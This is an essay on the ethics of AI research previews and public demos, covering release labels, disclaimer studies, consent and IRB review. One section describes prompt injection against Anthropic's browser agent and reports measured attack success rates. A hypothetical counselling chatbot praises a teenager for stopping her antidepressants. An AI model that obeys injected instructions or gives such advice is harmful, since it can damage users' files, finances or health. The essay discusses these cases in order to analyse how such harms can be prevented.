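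In its background document, PauseAI says the late report violated the spirit of the testing commitment. It alleges an explicit violation only in Google's failure to say whether governments had tested the model, even when reporters asked. This second charge is stronger because it doesn't depend on what "deployment" means. Google did answer about five months after the release.

Companies have also given other justifications when safety reports were late or missing. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research, a tool that writes long research summaries, 22 days after launch. It published none for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". Even without the word "experimental", Google could have found another reason to delay.

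Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the signatories, compared Google to a carmaker asking the public for feedback when the brakes fail. The comparison is a little unfair, because most wrong answers do less harm than a car crash and Google said it had tested the model. Carmakers test prototypes on public roads, but with only a few cars and trained drivers. An AI company can similarly limit a prototype to a small group of trained testers.

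### A preview that limited its users

In August 2025 Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude for Chrome, an agent that can click buttons and fill in forms in a user's web browser. The company admitted 1,000 subscribers from a waiting list. The main danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them instead of the user's. The agent could then delete files or spend money, so a failure can harm its user much more than a wrong answer from a chatbot.

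Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reported at the start that, in the company's own tests, 23.6% of attacks on the agent succeeded without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Anthropic blocked the agent from some categories of sites, including financial services. It asked for testers without safety-critical or otherwise sensitive setups, and advised them not to use the agent on medical or legal sites. It said it wanted to get these success rates much closer to zero before making the agent more widely available.

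Publishing the rates also made it easier to criticise the decision to launch. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when it would be a good idea to release such an agent. The figure came from the agent's autonomous mode, which Anthropic did not recommend. By default, users had to approve risky actions, but people who approve actions all day may stop reading them, so Willison's objection is still serious. Critics of Gemini 2.5 Pro had no published test results to discuss for the first three weeks.

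Anthropic expanded access in stages, and three of its announcements gave failure rates:

| Date | Who could use it | Share of test attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, research preview | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% |
| November 2025, beta | All Max subscribers | 1.4% to 2.4%, depending on the model |
| August 2026, general release | All paying subscribers | 0% to 0.3% for the newest models, on a harder test |

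The rates are not directly comparable because the tests changed between these dates. When Anthropic launched the beta, it wrote that even a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk". By 2026 its newest models had resisted every attack in an older test, and it introduced a harder one. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that 16.7% of attacks in the harder test succeeded against the best model and safeguards of November 2025. So subscribers who joined the beta because of the low rate were less safe against skilled attackers than they might have thought. Anthropic disclosed this itself, but a low attack success rate covers only the attacks that testers thought to include.

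Even so, "research preview" had a fairly definite meaning in this case. The preview had a known number of testers, a danger that had been measured, and a condition for admitting more people. Keeping the group small also limited harm to people outside it, such as those whose private emails were in a tester's inbox.

A company may also limit a preview because a government asks it to. In June 2026 OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to a limited preview at the request of US officials, who would approve access "customer by customer", according to a staff memo described in *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI* (Wright, 2026). Altman told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. Most people could not use GPT-5.6 during this preview, whereas any developer can use the models Google lists as previews in a live service.

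### Do warnings change how people use AI?

A label works as a warning only if it helps people decide when to trust the system. Researchers have tested disclaimers more specific than "research preview", with mixed results.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people logic questions from the US law school admission test and photographs of jars whose beans they had to count. Participants answered each question, saw advice from a language model and then answered again. The researchers had deliberately made much of the advice wrong. One group also saw a sentence under the advice reminding them to verify it.

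The reminder helped with the logic questions. When the advice was wrong, people who had seen the reminder stuck to their own judgement 56% of the time, compared with 44% of those who had not. They also followed good advice slightly more often (71% against 66%), though this could be chance. This is the right pattern, because a warning that makes people ignore all advice is of little use. But people who had just read the reminder still accepted bad advice 44% of the time, and on the jars it did not clearly help them tell good advice from bad. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a notice that never changes. Their participants saw it for about ten minutes, while a daily chatbot user may see the same line for years.

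Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, studied health questions with 500 adults in the United States. One group saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes". The others first went through a series of cards describing particular risks, with examples. Everyone then read the same five chatbot conversations, about topics such as diabetes and loneliness.

People who saw the cards trusted AI less for health information, scoring it 2.73 out of 5 on average, against 3.13 for those who saw the short line. Cards written specifically about health lowered trust further. But on average the cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to use AI (3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference small enough to be chance). People who already understood AI fairly well did become more confident after reading about the risks, while those who knew less mainly became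 more distrustful.

The effect also depended on the task. After reading the cards, people were less inclined to choose AI over an ordinary web search for medical questions and for help living with a condition, but they still preferred AI for companionship. A general warning may therefore help lonely users least, and they can be among the most vulnerable.

Zhou and colleagues did not test a group without a warning, so their experiment can't show whether the short line is better than nothing. They also asked people about their trust rather than observing their real health decisions. Participants had to wait five seconds on each card and answer questions about it, which visitors who want to try a new chatbot would probably not put up with.

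Neither experiment tested the words "research preview". The phrase probably works no better than these disclaimers, since it contains no warning about what might go wrong and no request to check anything. Someone outside the industry could easily take "preview" to mean an early look at something good.

### Fair warning or shifted responsibility?

Law Insider's *Alpha/Beta Services Sample Clauses* describes the usual clause for unfinished software as a way both to set users' expectations and to limit the provider's liability. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, offer anything in "alpha, preview, early access, or beta" as is and do not promise that users' content will be secure. OpenAI normally agrees, with some exceptions, to cover business customers if someone sues them because the model's output infringes a copyright, but this cover does not apply to previews.

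This is a reasonable bargain for a company with lawyers, which can read the terms, avoid using the preview for anything important, and wait for the stable version if the risk seems too high. A member of the public who sees a small grey label beside a text box is in a much weaker position. The label does not show how often the system fails, and the evidence on disclaimers suggests that it will not help them much in judging when to believe the system.

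The best defence of the label is that some testing has to happen in public. Anthropic argued that internal tests could not reproduce everything people do in a browser, which is close to Mollen's case for studying models in real use. OpenAI could fairly have said the same of ChatGPT in its first week. But this argument only supports giving some people access, and companies have used the label for releases open to everyone. A larger audience makes a release less like a test and exposes more people to faults the company has not yet found.

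A research label is therefore most believable when the company also acts against its commercial interest, such as by turning customers away or publishing an embarrassing failure rate. Anthropic did both with its browser agent. OpenAI was open about ChatGPT's faults but kept admitting people after its expectations had proved wrong. Google used the label to explain why it had not yet published its safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave users less information than they would otherwise have had.

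Dropping the label would not necessarily return much responsibility to the company. For example, OpenAI's terms make users responsible for whatever its personal agents, called dots, do on their behalf, including purchases, whether or not OpenAI calls the agents a preview.

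## Are the people who use a demo research subjects, and what are they owed?

Whether a demo's users are research subjects depends mostly on what the team does with their conversations. A company that calls a release "research" implies that they may be. Researchers owe the people they study, among other things, a real chance to refuse.

If a demo team keeps no record of conversations and only wants readers of its paper to try the model, a visitor is much like someone trying a free app. If the team saves conversations to look for failures, as Meta did with BlenderBot 3, the visitor is supplying data for a study. Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, distinguishes researchers who observe what would have happened anyway from those who cause the events they study. He cites the legal scholar James Grimmelmann's view that causing the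 events adds to a researcher's responsibility. A demo team causes the conversations it studies, since they would not happen without the demo. Visitors whose conversations the team records and studies are therefore research subjects in the moral sense, though ethics committees and regulators may use narrower definitions.

### Latitude, equal treatment or more care?

People who favor lenient rules for demos point out that demos are free, mostly temporary, and usually carry a warning, and that the public gets the results. A visitor who needs a dependable answer can go elsewhere. They also argue that strict rules would burden small labs most, and that the public would then learn about AI systems mainly from the companies that sell them.

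They can add that research already faces stricter rules than similar activities. A scientist needs an ethics board's approval to interview people and a journalist doesn't, which Mollen discusses as "research exceptionalism". In *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024) describe a related "A/B illusion", in which people object to a company comparing two versions of a service on its users, but would accept it giving either version to everyone. Their example is a January 2012 experiment in which Facebook changed the news feeds of over 600,000 people for a week without telling them. It seems odd to object to a lab releasing a barely tested chatbot for research if a company may release one for profit.

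Gupta and colleagues express the trade-off as a formula for the value of a test, *a*:

u(a) = E[information gained] − Σ wⱼ E[harmⱼ] − E[cost]

E stands for the expected amount, since nobody knows the results in advance. Each type of harm, such as lost privacy or unfairness, has a weight *w* for how much it matters. A demo that reveals a lot at little risk scores well, which is the argument for giving demos latitude. But the formula adds everyone's harm together, so, as Gupta and colleagues warn, two tests can have the same total while spreading the harm very differently. Thousands of people might learn a little from a demo while one visitor follows its advice and ends up in hospital. Gupta and colleagues also warn that teams may play down immediate harm by appealing to vaguer future benefits.

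The case for treating demos and products equally is that they can harm a person just as badly. Someone who drinks alcohol with a painkiller on a chatbot's advice gets just as ill whether the chatbot belongs to a lab or a company, even though a free, temporary demo may harm fewer people.

Mollen (2024) argues more generally for equal treatment, although he compares university research with research by companies and public bodies. He considers whether a difference in risk, setting, goals or professional role could justify different ethical rules. He finds risky and harmless projects in both groups. Both groups work in the same real-world settings, and either may seek profit, public benefit or knowledge for its own sake. He is less sure about professional roles, but objects to putting the heaviest duties on whichever profession was most willing to accept them.

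Mollen also worries that unequal rules encourage evasion. Cornell University researchers worked on the Facebook study, but Facebook had collected the data, so Cornell's ethics board decided it had nothing to review. He does not accuse the researchers of planning this. Someone who wanted to avoid scrutiny could do something similar with a demo by calling it a product when asked about consent and a research prototype when asked about safety tests.

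Treating academics and companies equally still leaves open how strict the rules should be. Grimmelmann has argued that if companies may experiment on social media users without consent or review, we should discuss exempting academics too. Mollen would rather raise the standard for everyone else.

The argument for taking more care with demo visitors is that they use a system few people have tried and supply data, usually unpaid. These are good reasons for care with any system that is untested or collects data, but they don't reliably distinguish demos from products. Many companies also use customers' conversations to improve their products, and a lab's demo of a small, familiar model may behave more predictably than a company's newest release.

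### Technology as a social experiment

The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) describes a broader version of the same puzzle. It points out that we would insist on a decade of trials for a revolutionary cancer drug, but Apple could launch the iPhone without any, even though nobody knew how near-universal smartphone use would affect society.

The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed in a 1983 textbook that engineering is a form of social experiment. The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel has developed the idea furthest. He starts from a dilemma described by David Collingridge. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows its effects, and by the time they are known it may be too entrenched to change. Because predicting the effects helps only partly, *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) recommends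 introducing technologies gradually, watching what happens and making changes in response. He thinks releasing a technology is an experiment whether or not anyone calls it one, so we may as well run it responsibly.

To work out what "responsibly" means, he reviewed three codes for research on people: the Nuremberg Code (which followed the trials of Nazi doctors), the Declaration of Helsinki, and the US rules known as the Common Rule. He grouped their requirements under general principles and adapted them to technology to produce sixteen conditions.

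| Principle | Van de Poel's conditions | How a demo tends to do |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | No other reasonable way to learn the risks and benefits; monitoring that respects privacy; readiness to change or stop; contained risks; deliberate scaling up; flexibility, without lock-in; no damage to society's resilience | Easy to stop if the team has kept the weights; often opens to everyone at once |
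| Doing good | A reasonable expectation of social benefit; clear responsibilities | Depends on whether anyone studies the results |
| Respect for autonomy | Informed subjects; approval by a democratically legitimate body; a say in the experiment; freedom to withdraw | Easy to leave; almost never has democratic approval |
| Justice | Protection or special benefit for vulnerable people, or their exclusion; fair shares of risk and benefit; reversible harm, or compensation | Difficult, because the team rarely knows who its visitors are |

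The condition about gradual scaling up would have helped most with the withdrawn demos, which opened to everyone at once. Requiring democratic approval makes sense for nuclear power but not for a web page that translates sentences.

*Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025), which van de Poel co-wrote, shows how to apply the conditions in proportion to how much classroom AI does without a teacher. It sorts the software into six levels, recommending step-by-step testing for the lower three and requiring it for the upper three, where the teacher hands supervision over to the software. A similar scale for demos could start from the worst harm a wrong answer might cause. Iconary, the drawing game, would need very little testing, and a demo that discusses medicines would need a lot.

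The philosopher Martin Peterson thinks the social-experiment frame is irrelevant. According to the summary of his textbook chapter in Oxford University Press' *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, the proposal replaces the question "is this technology ethically acceptable?" with "is it an ethically acceptable social experiment?", which may be easier to answer. Peterson objects that we still want an answer to the original question. Van de Poel (2013) called this objection seemingly straightforward and set out to answer it in *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments*. Peterson (2017) responded in *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* by criticising three possible reasons for adopting the frame.

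Peterson is right that calling something an experiment makes no moral difference by itself. A chatbot's bad advice about a painkiller is dangerous because it may harm the person who follows it, whether or not the chatbot is called an experiment. But his objection matters less for demos than for technology in general. Van de Poel admits that there is no clear experimenter when a technology spreads through society, but a research demo is usually run by an identifiable team that keeps logs. We can see that this team is doing research on people without relying on a theory of society as a laboratory.

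Linnet Taylor, a professor at Tilburg University, argues in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology) that social media and AI companies constantly experiment on people without the institutional checks that medicine adopted after its own scandals. She partly blames the practice of keeping software in "continual beta", which gives companies a permanent population to observe. She calls generative AI an "extreme case" of unregulated experimentation, and objects that current regulation makes individuals responsible for AI safety when they are the subjects of the experiments.

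Her complaint about responsibility fits demos well. A team that relies on tick-boxes and "use at your own risk" notices leaves visitors to manage a danger that the team itself doesn't fully understand. Her other examples, which include biometric and payment systems tested in refugee camps and rent-free homes given to families in return for being subjects of a marketing experiment, fit less well. A refugee who needs food can't easily refuse an eye scan, but someone who dislikes a demo can close the page. Medicine's checks also exist because of the risk of serious bodily injury, which most demos don't pose.

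### Four principles, applied to a demo

In his paper on language models, Mollen sets aside the social-experiment frame and asks what research ethics requires of people who test AI in real settings. Like van de Poel, he uses the four principles of the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. A public demo does better on some points than the school and office trials he discusses, and worse on others.

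Mollen defines harm as any wrongful setback to a person's interests, including a violation of their rights, so a leaked conversation counts even if nobody is physically hurt. He points out that researchers can't compensate people they can't identify, which is a problem for anonymous demos. If a student reads the logs and finds that the chatbot told a visitor three days earlier to mix alcohol and opioids, the lab can fix the model but can't warn the visitor. Asking for an email address would solve this, but it would also attach a name to a sensitive conversation. Anonymity is the better choice for a low-risk demo, but a team whose demo gives health advice should at least consider collecting contact details.

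The principle of doing good requires researchers who impose risks to reasonably believe that their work will benefit society. A practical test for a demo is whether the team has a question that the conversations could help answer and someone with time to read them. Keeping thousands of conversations that nobody will read creates a privacy risk without any benefit. Mollen also worries that private companies increasingly decide what researchers study and keep the findings to themselves. Meta responded well to this worry by releasing BlenderBot's conversations, though the release increased the privacy risk.

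On respect for autonomy, Mollen asks whether people know research is going on, can opt out and keep control of their data. Demos do fairly well here, because nobody has to visit a research group's web page, whereas an employee may not be able to avoid a chatbot that their office is testing. Control of the data is harder, because it depends on what happens after the visitor leaves.

Demos do worst on justice, which concerns who carries the risks and who gets the benefits. Researchers running a school trial have a class list, so they can give extra protection to pupils who need it. Mollen notes that researchers who don't know who their subjects are cannot do this. A free demo may also attract people who can't afford the alternative. If a lab offers free legal answers, some visitors will be curious lawyers and others will be tenants facing eviction. The tenants have much more to lose from a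 mistake, and a better legal chatbot may arrive too late to help them.

### Which parts of consent can a notice deliver?

Consent is the usual way to respect autonomy in research. Trott's *Informed consent is central to research ethics* explains that the Belmont Report, a 1978 US statement of research ethics, breaks consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Subjects must get the relevant facts in a form they can follow, be capable of understanding them, and be free of unjustified pressure. The codes that van de Poel studied also give subjects a right to withdraw. Most demos try to meet all these requirements with a notice and a button.

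**Information** is the part that a notice can deliver best. A few lines can tell visitors that the system is a research prototype, who will read their conversations, how long the team will keep them and whether it may publish them. The team needn't explain its whole hypothesis. Trott notes that someone running a Turing test, in which people guess whether they are talking to a human or a machine, can wait until afterwards to reveal the answer. Chatbot Arena similarly hides the models' names until people have voted. Research ethics allows outright deception only under narrow conditions, which include low risk, valuable research and an explanation immediately afterwards. The Zurich researchers who passed off AI-written comments as human on Reddit never asked their subjects for consent.

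One objection Van de Poel raises to relying on informed consent for new technology is that the information a sensible person would want may not exist yet. But a team can still say honestly in its notice what it hasn't checked. "We have not tested this system on medical questions" is much more useful than "may make mistakes".

**Comprehension** is much harder, because clicking doesn't show that someone has understood. Many people in Bo and colleagues' experiment followed bad advice just after reading a reminder to check it. They presumably understood the reminder, but not well enough to change what they did. A team could ask visitors a question such as "Who may read what you type?" and open the text box only to those who answer correctly. This would annoy visitors and drive some away. It seems excessive for a captioning demo but reasonable for one that invites people to describe their health.

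**Voluntariness** is usually not a problem, because using a demo is optional. WildChat offered free access in exchange for users' conversations, which is a fair offer to an adult who can easily get a chatbot elsewhere. Participation is less voluntary when a teacher assigns the demo as homework, or when a visitor in distress has nowhere else to turn. All these people see the same notice, and the team can't tell from a click who had a real alternative.

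Anyone can stop taking part in a demo by closing the page, but withdrawing their data is harder. A team that doesn't know visitors' names can't tell which conversation belongs to the person asking, and publishing or training on the conversation makes removal harder still. A workable solution is to give each visitor a random code and hold the data for, say, 30 days before using it. During that time, anyone with the code could have their conversation deleted without identifying themselves.

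In his doctoral thesis, *Prototype Ethics*, Mollen (2025) argues that much research in real settings can't honour informed consent or the right to withdraw without changing severely, so it needs new norms. This is convincing for self-driving cars on public roads, where pedestrians have no way to accept or refuse, but too pessimistic for web demos, where the team can ask each visitor for consent before the demo starts.

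Gupta and colleagues point out that asking people for consent can bias a test's results, because those who opt in may differ from those who refuse. A good compromise is to let people use the demo whether or not they share their conversations, as BlenderBot's users could. This is better than recording everybody, and the team still knows how many people declined, though not what they would have typed.

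### People who never clicked

Children can click to accept a demo's terms as easily as adults can, but the Nuremberg Code requires subjects to have the legal capacity to consent, and researchers normally ask a parent as well as the child. BlenderBot's terms allowed only adults, but this rule works only if people are truthful about their age. A team with an open page should assume that some visitors are children, particularly if the demo draws pictures, tells stories or helps with homework. The team can delete conversations in which a user mentions being at school, which protects the child's privacy, but the child has already read the demo's replies. If a demo would be unsafe for a 13-year-old, it is more honest for the team to use real age checks or gated access, which limits use to people who register or qualify, than to rely on users to state their age truthfully.

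People named in prompts, such as those in letters that users paste in for translation, have even less say. If a woman pastes in her sister's medical letter, asking the sister for consent isn't practical, and the sister will probably never know that she is in the dataset. Van de Poel's doubts about individual consent are most persuasive here. He argues that researchers often can't identify everyone a technology affects, and that giving each of them a veto could block large benefits. The team should protect these people by limiting what it does with the data. It can keep conversations only for a short time, remove identifying details, and exclude from any public release the kinds of request that most often contain other people's letters.

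A demo can also produce false statements about real people. Galactica credited invented papers to real researchers, which is less serious than accusing someone of an invented crime. The visitor's agreement can't excuse such statements, because nobody can waive another person's interest in their reputation. The team is more responsible for them than for a name a visitor enters in a prompt, because its own system wrote them. It can block questions about private individuals and provide a complaints address that people can find without using the demo.

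Consent doesn't distinguish demos from products in these cases, because the sister and the slandered researcher never chose to deal with either. What they are owed doesn't depend on whether the user was a customer or a volunteer, so demos and products should be held to the same standard when they affect people outside the conversation.

### An invented example: the counselling chatbot

In this hypothetical example, a university group has trained a chatbot called Harbour to respond to worries as a counsellor might, by asking questions and suggesting other ways of seeing the problem. The group puts Harbour online for twelve weeks, free and with no account needed. The group tells visitors in a notice that Harbour is a research prototype and not a therapist, and that the group records conversations and may publish them without names. Visitors tick a box to accept this and confirm that they are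 at least 18.

Maya, who is 16, ticks the box. She writes that she stopped taking her antidepressants last week because her brother Daniel thinks they are for weak people. Harbour congratulates her on taking control of her life. A student reads the exchange three days later and has no way to reach her.

Judged as a product, Harbour is defective. People with worries will obviously mention medication, and stopping antidepressants abruptly can be dangerous. The group should have tested for this, given the chatbot a safe reply and put a crisis line on the page. The words "not a therapist" are little help on a page that invites people to discuss their problems as they would with a therapist. A tick-box is also a poor age check for a service likely to attract unhappy teenagers. These faults matter just as much even though Harbour is free and closes in twelve weeks.

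If the group fixed all this and Harbour passed its safety tests, a product reviewer could reasonably let it open to everyone. The reviewer would check that the page didn't promise more than the evidence supported and that the privacy terms were clear, but wouldn't ask whether the group was going to learn anything.

Judged as research, Harbour has those faults and several others. Van de Poel's conditions require the group to use other reasonable ways of learning first. The researchers could have started with actors playing clients, then moved to thirty adult volunteers with a counsellor reading along, and only then to a larger group. Dekker and colleagues would want the researchers to write down beforehand why they expect a benefit, who is responsible for what, and which events would make them stop. They also advise asking users directly about problems when software works without close human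 supervision. This would matter for Harbour because people might put off seeing a real counsellor, and they wouldn't use a "report" button to say so.

Maya's consent also falls short of the standard for research. She was too young to give it alone, she may have been too upset to take in the notice, and she can't withdraw her conversation. Daniel did not consent at all. The support service Koko was heavily criticized in 2023 for using AI to help write messages to people seeking emotional support, so the group could not reasonably claim that such problems were unforeseen.

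| Issue | Harbour as a product | Harbour as research |
|---|---|---|
| The reply about antidepressants | Unacceptable: fix it or close the service | Unacceptable: stop under a rule written in advance |
| Opening to everyone on day one | Acceptable after good safety tests | Too early without smaller, supervised trials |
| Nobody knows whether it helps | A fault if the page promises help | Acceptable if visitors know, and the study could find out |
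| Keeping conversations | Acceptable under clear privacy terms | Needs specific consent and a way to withdraw |
| Closing after twelve weeks | Users need notice and somewhere else to go | The same, and possibly continued access if it worked |

The last row comes from the Declaration of Helsinki, which asks researchers to consider what subjects will have after a trial ends. Someone who has talked to Harbour every night for three months may miss it badly, even if the group announced the closing date clearly.

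The two verdicts are the same for the reply that could hurt Maya, so calling the demo research doesn't let the group lower its safety standards, though it does give them some leeway on usefulness. A company shouldn't sell a counselling service without evidence that it helps, but researchers may offer one to informed volunteers because they don't yet know whether it helps. In return, they have to proceed more slowly and ask permission more carefully before keeping what people tell them.

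The group could avoid most of the extra duties by recording nothing, since its visitors would then not be supplying data. This would often be the best choice for a translation demo, but it would be a bad one for Harbour, because the student would never have read Maya's conversation and the chatbot would have gone on congratulating people for stopping their medication.

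## Who reviews a demo before it goes online?

A competent reviewer would have caught Harbour's faults before it opened. In the United States, though, nobody has the general job of reviewing demos. Universities have institutional review boards (IRBs) to review research on human subjects, but many demos never reach them. Companies mostly decide for themselves what to review, and conference organisers see a demo only after somebody has built it.

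### Four questions for a demo

IRBs work under the Common Rule, which covers research on people that a participating federal department or agency conducts, supports or regulates. Many universities voluntarily apply the same standard to their other research on people.

Suppose a university lab with a federal grant wants to put a translation demo online. The definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) lead to four questions.

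The lab first has to decide whether the demo is research, which means a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A page that only lets readers try the model from a paper probably isn't research. If the lab collects translations to find out where such models fail, it is doing research, whether or not it publishes the results. Some developers argue that gathering data just to train or check a model doesn't count, because they are building a tool. SACHRP, a committee that advised the US Department of Health and Human Services on human research, mostly rejected this argument in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). It accepted the argument only if the model is intended for use on the original data alone, which can't be true of a demo that translates strangers' letters.

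The next question is whether the research involves human subjects. A human subject is "a living individual about whom an investigator" either gets information by intervening or interacting with the person, and then studies it, or obtains or uses private information that identifies the person. "Interaction" includes communication between investigator and subject, which may cover a chat with the lab's chatbot. UW-La Crosse's *IRB Tipsheet*, guidance that the Wisconsin university updated in August 2025, treats a study of people's exchanges with a chatbot as collecting data through interaction or intervention. That seems right, since the lab put the chatbot there to collect the conversations.

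The words "about whom" are harder to apply, because a lab can say that it is studying its model and not its visitors. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, report that IRBs such as Stanford's treat research on an algorithm as outside their remit for this reason. SACHRP disagreed, because it thought the regulation was never meant to make anyone ask whether personal information is really "about" a person, and that asking would needlessly complicate decisions. In an earlier version of its advice, which HHS published in July 2022, SACHRP said more bluntly that people are human subjects if AI research uses their identifiable private information. The same demo could therefore need review at one university and not at another. With BlenderBot 3, the line between studying the model and studying its visitors was hard to draw, since Meta was studying its chatbot but retrained the filter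 on messages that visitors had typed.

The third question is whether the information is identifiable, meaning that the investigator knows or could readily work out whose it is. Visitors are human subjects if the lab gets its information by interacting with them, even if it never learns their names. Identifiability matters more for people who did not visit. When a woman pastes in her sister's medical letter and the lab studies it, the lab is using identifiable private information about the sister, so on the wording of the rule the sister may be a human subject too. SACHRP doubted that the test still works, because researchers can now combine datasets to identify people whose names have been removed. The Common Rule requires federal agencies to re-examine the definition at least every four years, and in 2022 SACHRP called the re-examination overdue.

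Finally, the research may qualify for an exemption, such as the one for "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree beforehand. The interventions must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a lasting bad effect, and the researchers must have no reason to expect that people will find them offensive or embarrassing. The regulation gives playing an online game as an example, so Iconary, AI2's drawing game, would fit easily. BlenderBot 3 would not, because its researchers knew it could be offensive. The lab must also meet a condition about the data, such as recording it without revealing anyone's identity. Because the exemption covers only adults, a lab that doesn't know its visitors' ages can't be sure of qualifying.

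Another exemption covers secondary research, which uses information collected for a different purpose. It applies if the information is publicly available, or if researchers record it without identities and don't try to contact or re-identify anyone. SACHRP thought that this could cover much AI research. A lab that downloads WildChat's published conversations would probably qualify, even though some of them contain names and addresses. Oddly, a demo's own team may be able to claim the exemption if it keeps its logs to fix bugs and decides a year later to study them, but not if it planned from the start to study the same conversations, because it was then collecting data for research.

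| Question | The demo keeps no logs | The team studies its logs | Another lab studies published logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it research? | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Are there human subjects? | No, because the lab obtains no information | Probably, unless the IRB thinks the study is only about the model | Only if the logs contain identifiable private information |
| Is it exempt? | The question doesn't arise | Possibly, if the demo is harmless and adults agree first | Probably, because the logs are public |
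| Likely review | None | Anything from a short check to a full IRB meeting | None, or a short check |

A demo that keeps no logs can therefore escape IRB review, however dangerous it is. The university's IRB would have had no authority over a version of Harbour without logs. The Common Rule protects people from whom researchers get information, but it doesn't require a safety inspection of what researchers offer the public. The rule also gives teams that want to avoid paperwork a reason to record nothing.

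*The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024), a workshop report from OHRP, the federal office that oversees IRBs, suggests that review of AI research in general is patchy. Iris Jenkins, who directs research integrity at Virginia Tech, told the workshop that many AI projects don't readily fit the definition of human subjects research, and that many of the others are exempt. She described a project that strips the names from private data and feeds the rest to an AI tool, and suspected that IRBs don't treat such cases consistently. Attendees also heard that IRBs see few of the AI projects that do involve participants.

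### What an IRB can and cannot consider

A demo that needs full review goes before an IRB, which has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. The IRB can require changes, refuse permission, or stop a study that has caused unexpected serious harm. University officials can't approve a study the IRB has refused. The lab has to report unforeseen problems promptly.

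Consent rules would also change the notices that many demos use. Researchers may not ask subjects to give up legal rights or to release the researchers from liability for negligence. "Use at your own risk", OpenAI's wording for experimental features, might well break that rule if a lab put it in a consent form.

But under the Common Rule, an IRB comparing risks with benefits should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. An IRB reviewing a demo like Galactica could consider what happens to a visitor who believes an invented reference, but probably not whether the same methods would later help people flood journals with fake papers.

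SACHRP wrote that most IRBs would read this clause as excluding harms to groups from their review, such as profiling or the reinforcement of existing bias. It also pointed out that an IRB may count the expected benefits of new knowledge to society but not the harms that may come from its use. SACHRP concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective".

There is a decent case for the clause. An IRB made up of a handful of academics and one outsider is not well placed to predict a technology's effects on society, and some members might use the power to block research whose conclusions they dislike. At the OHRP workshop, Eric Mah, a former head of several university IRB offices, also warned against "mission creep" for boards that already have too much to do. But the clause excludes these effects from IRB review without making anyone else responsible for considering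 them.

SACHRP asked HHS to consider formal guidance on how AI research might affect groups. HHS terminated the committee on 31 March 2025, so it can no longer pursue the request. According to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, the department disbanded 77 advisory boards that year, more than a quarter of the total.

Universities have also written their own guidance. UW-La Crosse tells researchers to explain in the consent form what data an AI tool will get, what the tool will do with it and whether it can be removed later. Researchers who don't know what the tool will do with the data should say so. The university also warns that text entered into an outside company's tool may be used to train it. Demo teams often overlook this, because a demo can depend on other companies' services without visitors noticing. For example, the Alpaca demo used OpenAI's moderation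 service as its filter. The guidance is useful, but it covers data and consent, and wouldn't help an IRB decide whether a chatbot's answers are safe enough for strangers.

Eto, Miller and Lifson (2026) propose matching the review of healthcare AI to a project's maturity and its potential effect on people. A public demo would be hard to place in this scheme because it is at an early stage but has a large audience. Reviewers would have to give the audience more weight, or an open health chatbot might get less scrutiny than a finished tool that six doctors use.

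### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Bernstein and colleagues set up the Ethics and Society Review at Stanford to address risks that the Common Rule bars IRBs from considering. To make sure busy researchers took part, a large AI institute at the university agreed to withhold its grants until applicants had completed the review.

Applicants submit a statement with their proposal, usually of a page or more. In the first part, they describe the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. In the second, they set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how their design follows them. Bernstein and colleagues added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and argue it was unlikely.

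The institute first judges proposals on their merits and picks the ones it wants to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel then read each one, including one reader from roughly the same field and one from a different field. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel recommends the project or asks the researchers to respond, sometimes more than once. It can also recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

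One team proposed putting AI tutors online and in schools. The panel asked whether schools might use the tutors to replace teachers, and whose data the team would train them on. It also pointed out that software built to keep as many students as possible might learn to concentrate on those who were unlikely to drop out anyway. The panel approved the project after the researchers promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present and to test them with varied groups of students.

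In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the seed projects for a response, and eventually supported every project. For 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panellists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the leaders of the seed projects, and 23 of the 35 replied. Of these, 58% said the process had influenced their design. All were willing to go through it again, although some only if they had to. The effect looked smaller in interviews, where four of 16 grantees could name a specific change and six more expected changes later. One engineering team reorganised its whole project around privacy. These results are self-reported, and a few researchers had applied for the grants partly because of the review, so the findings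 are encouraging but don't establish that the projects became safer.

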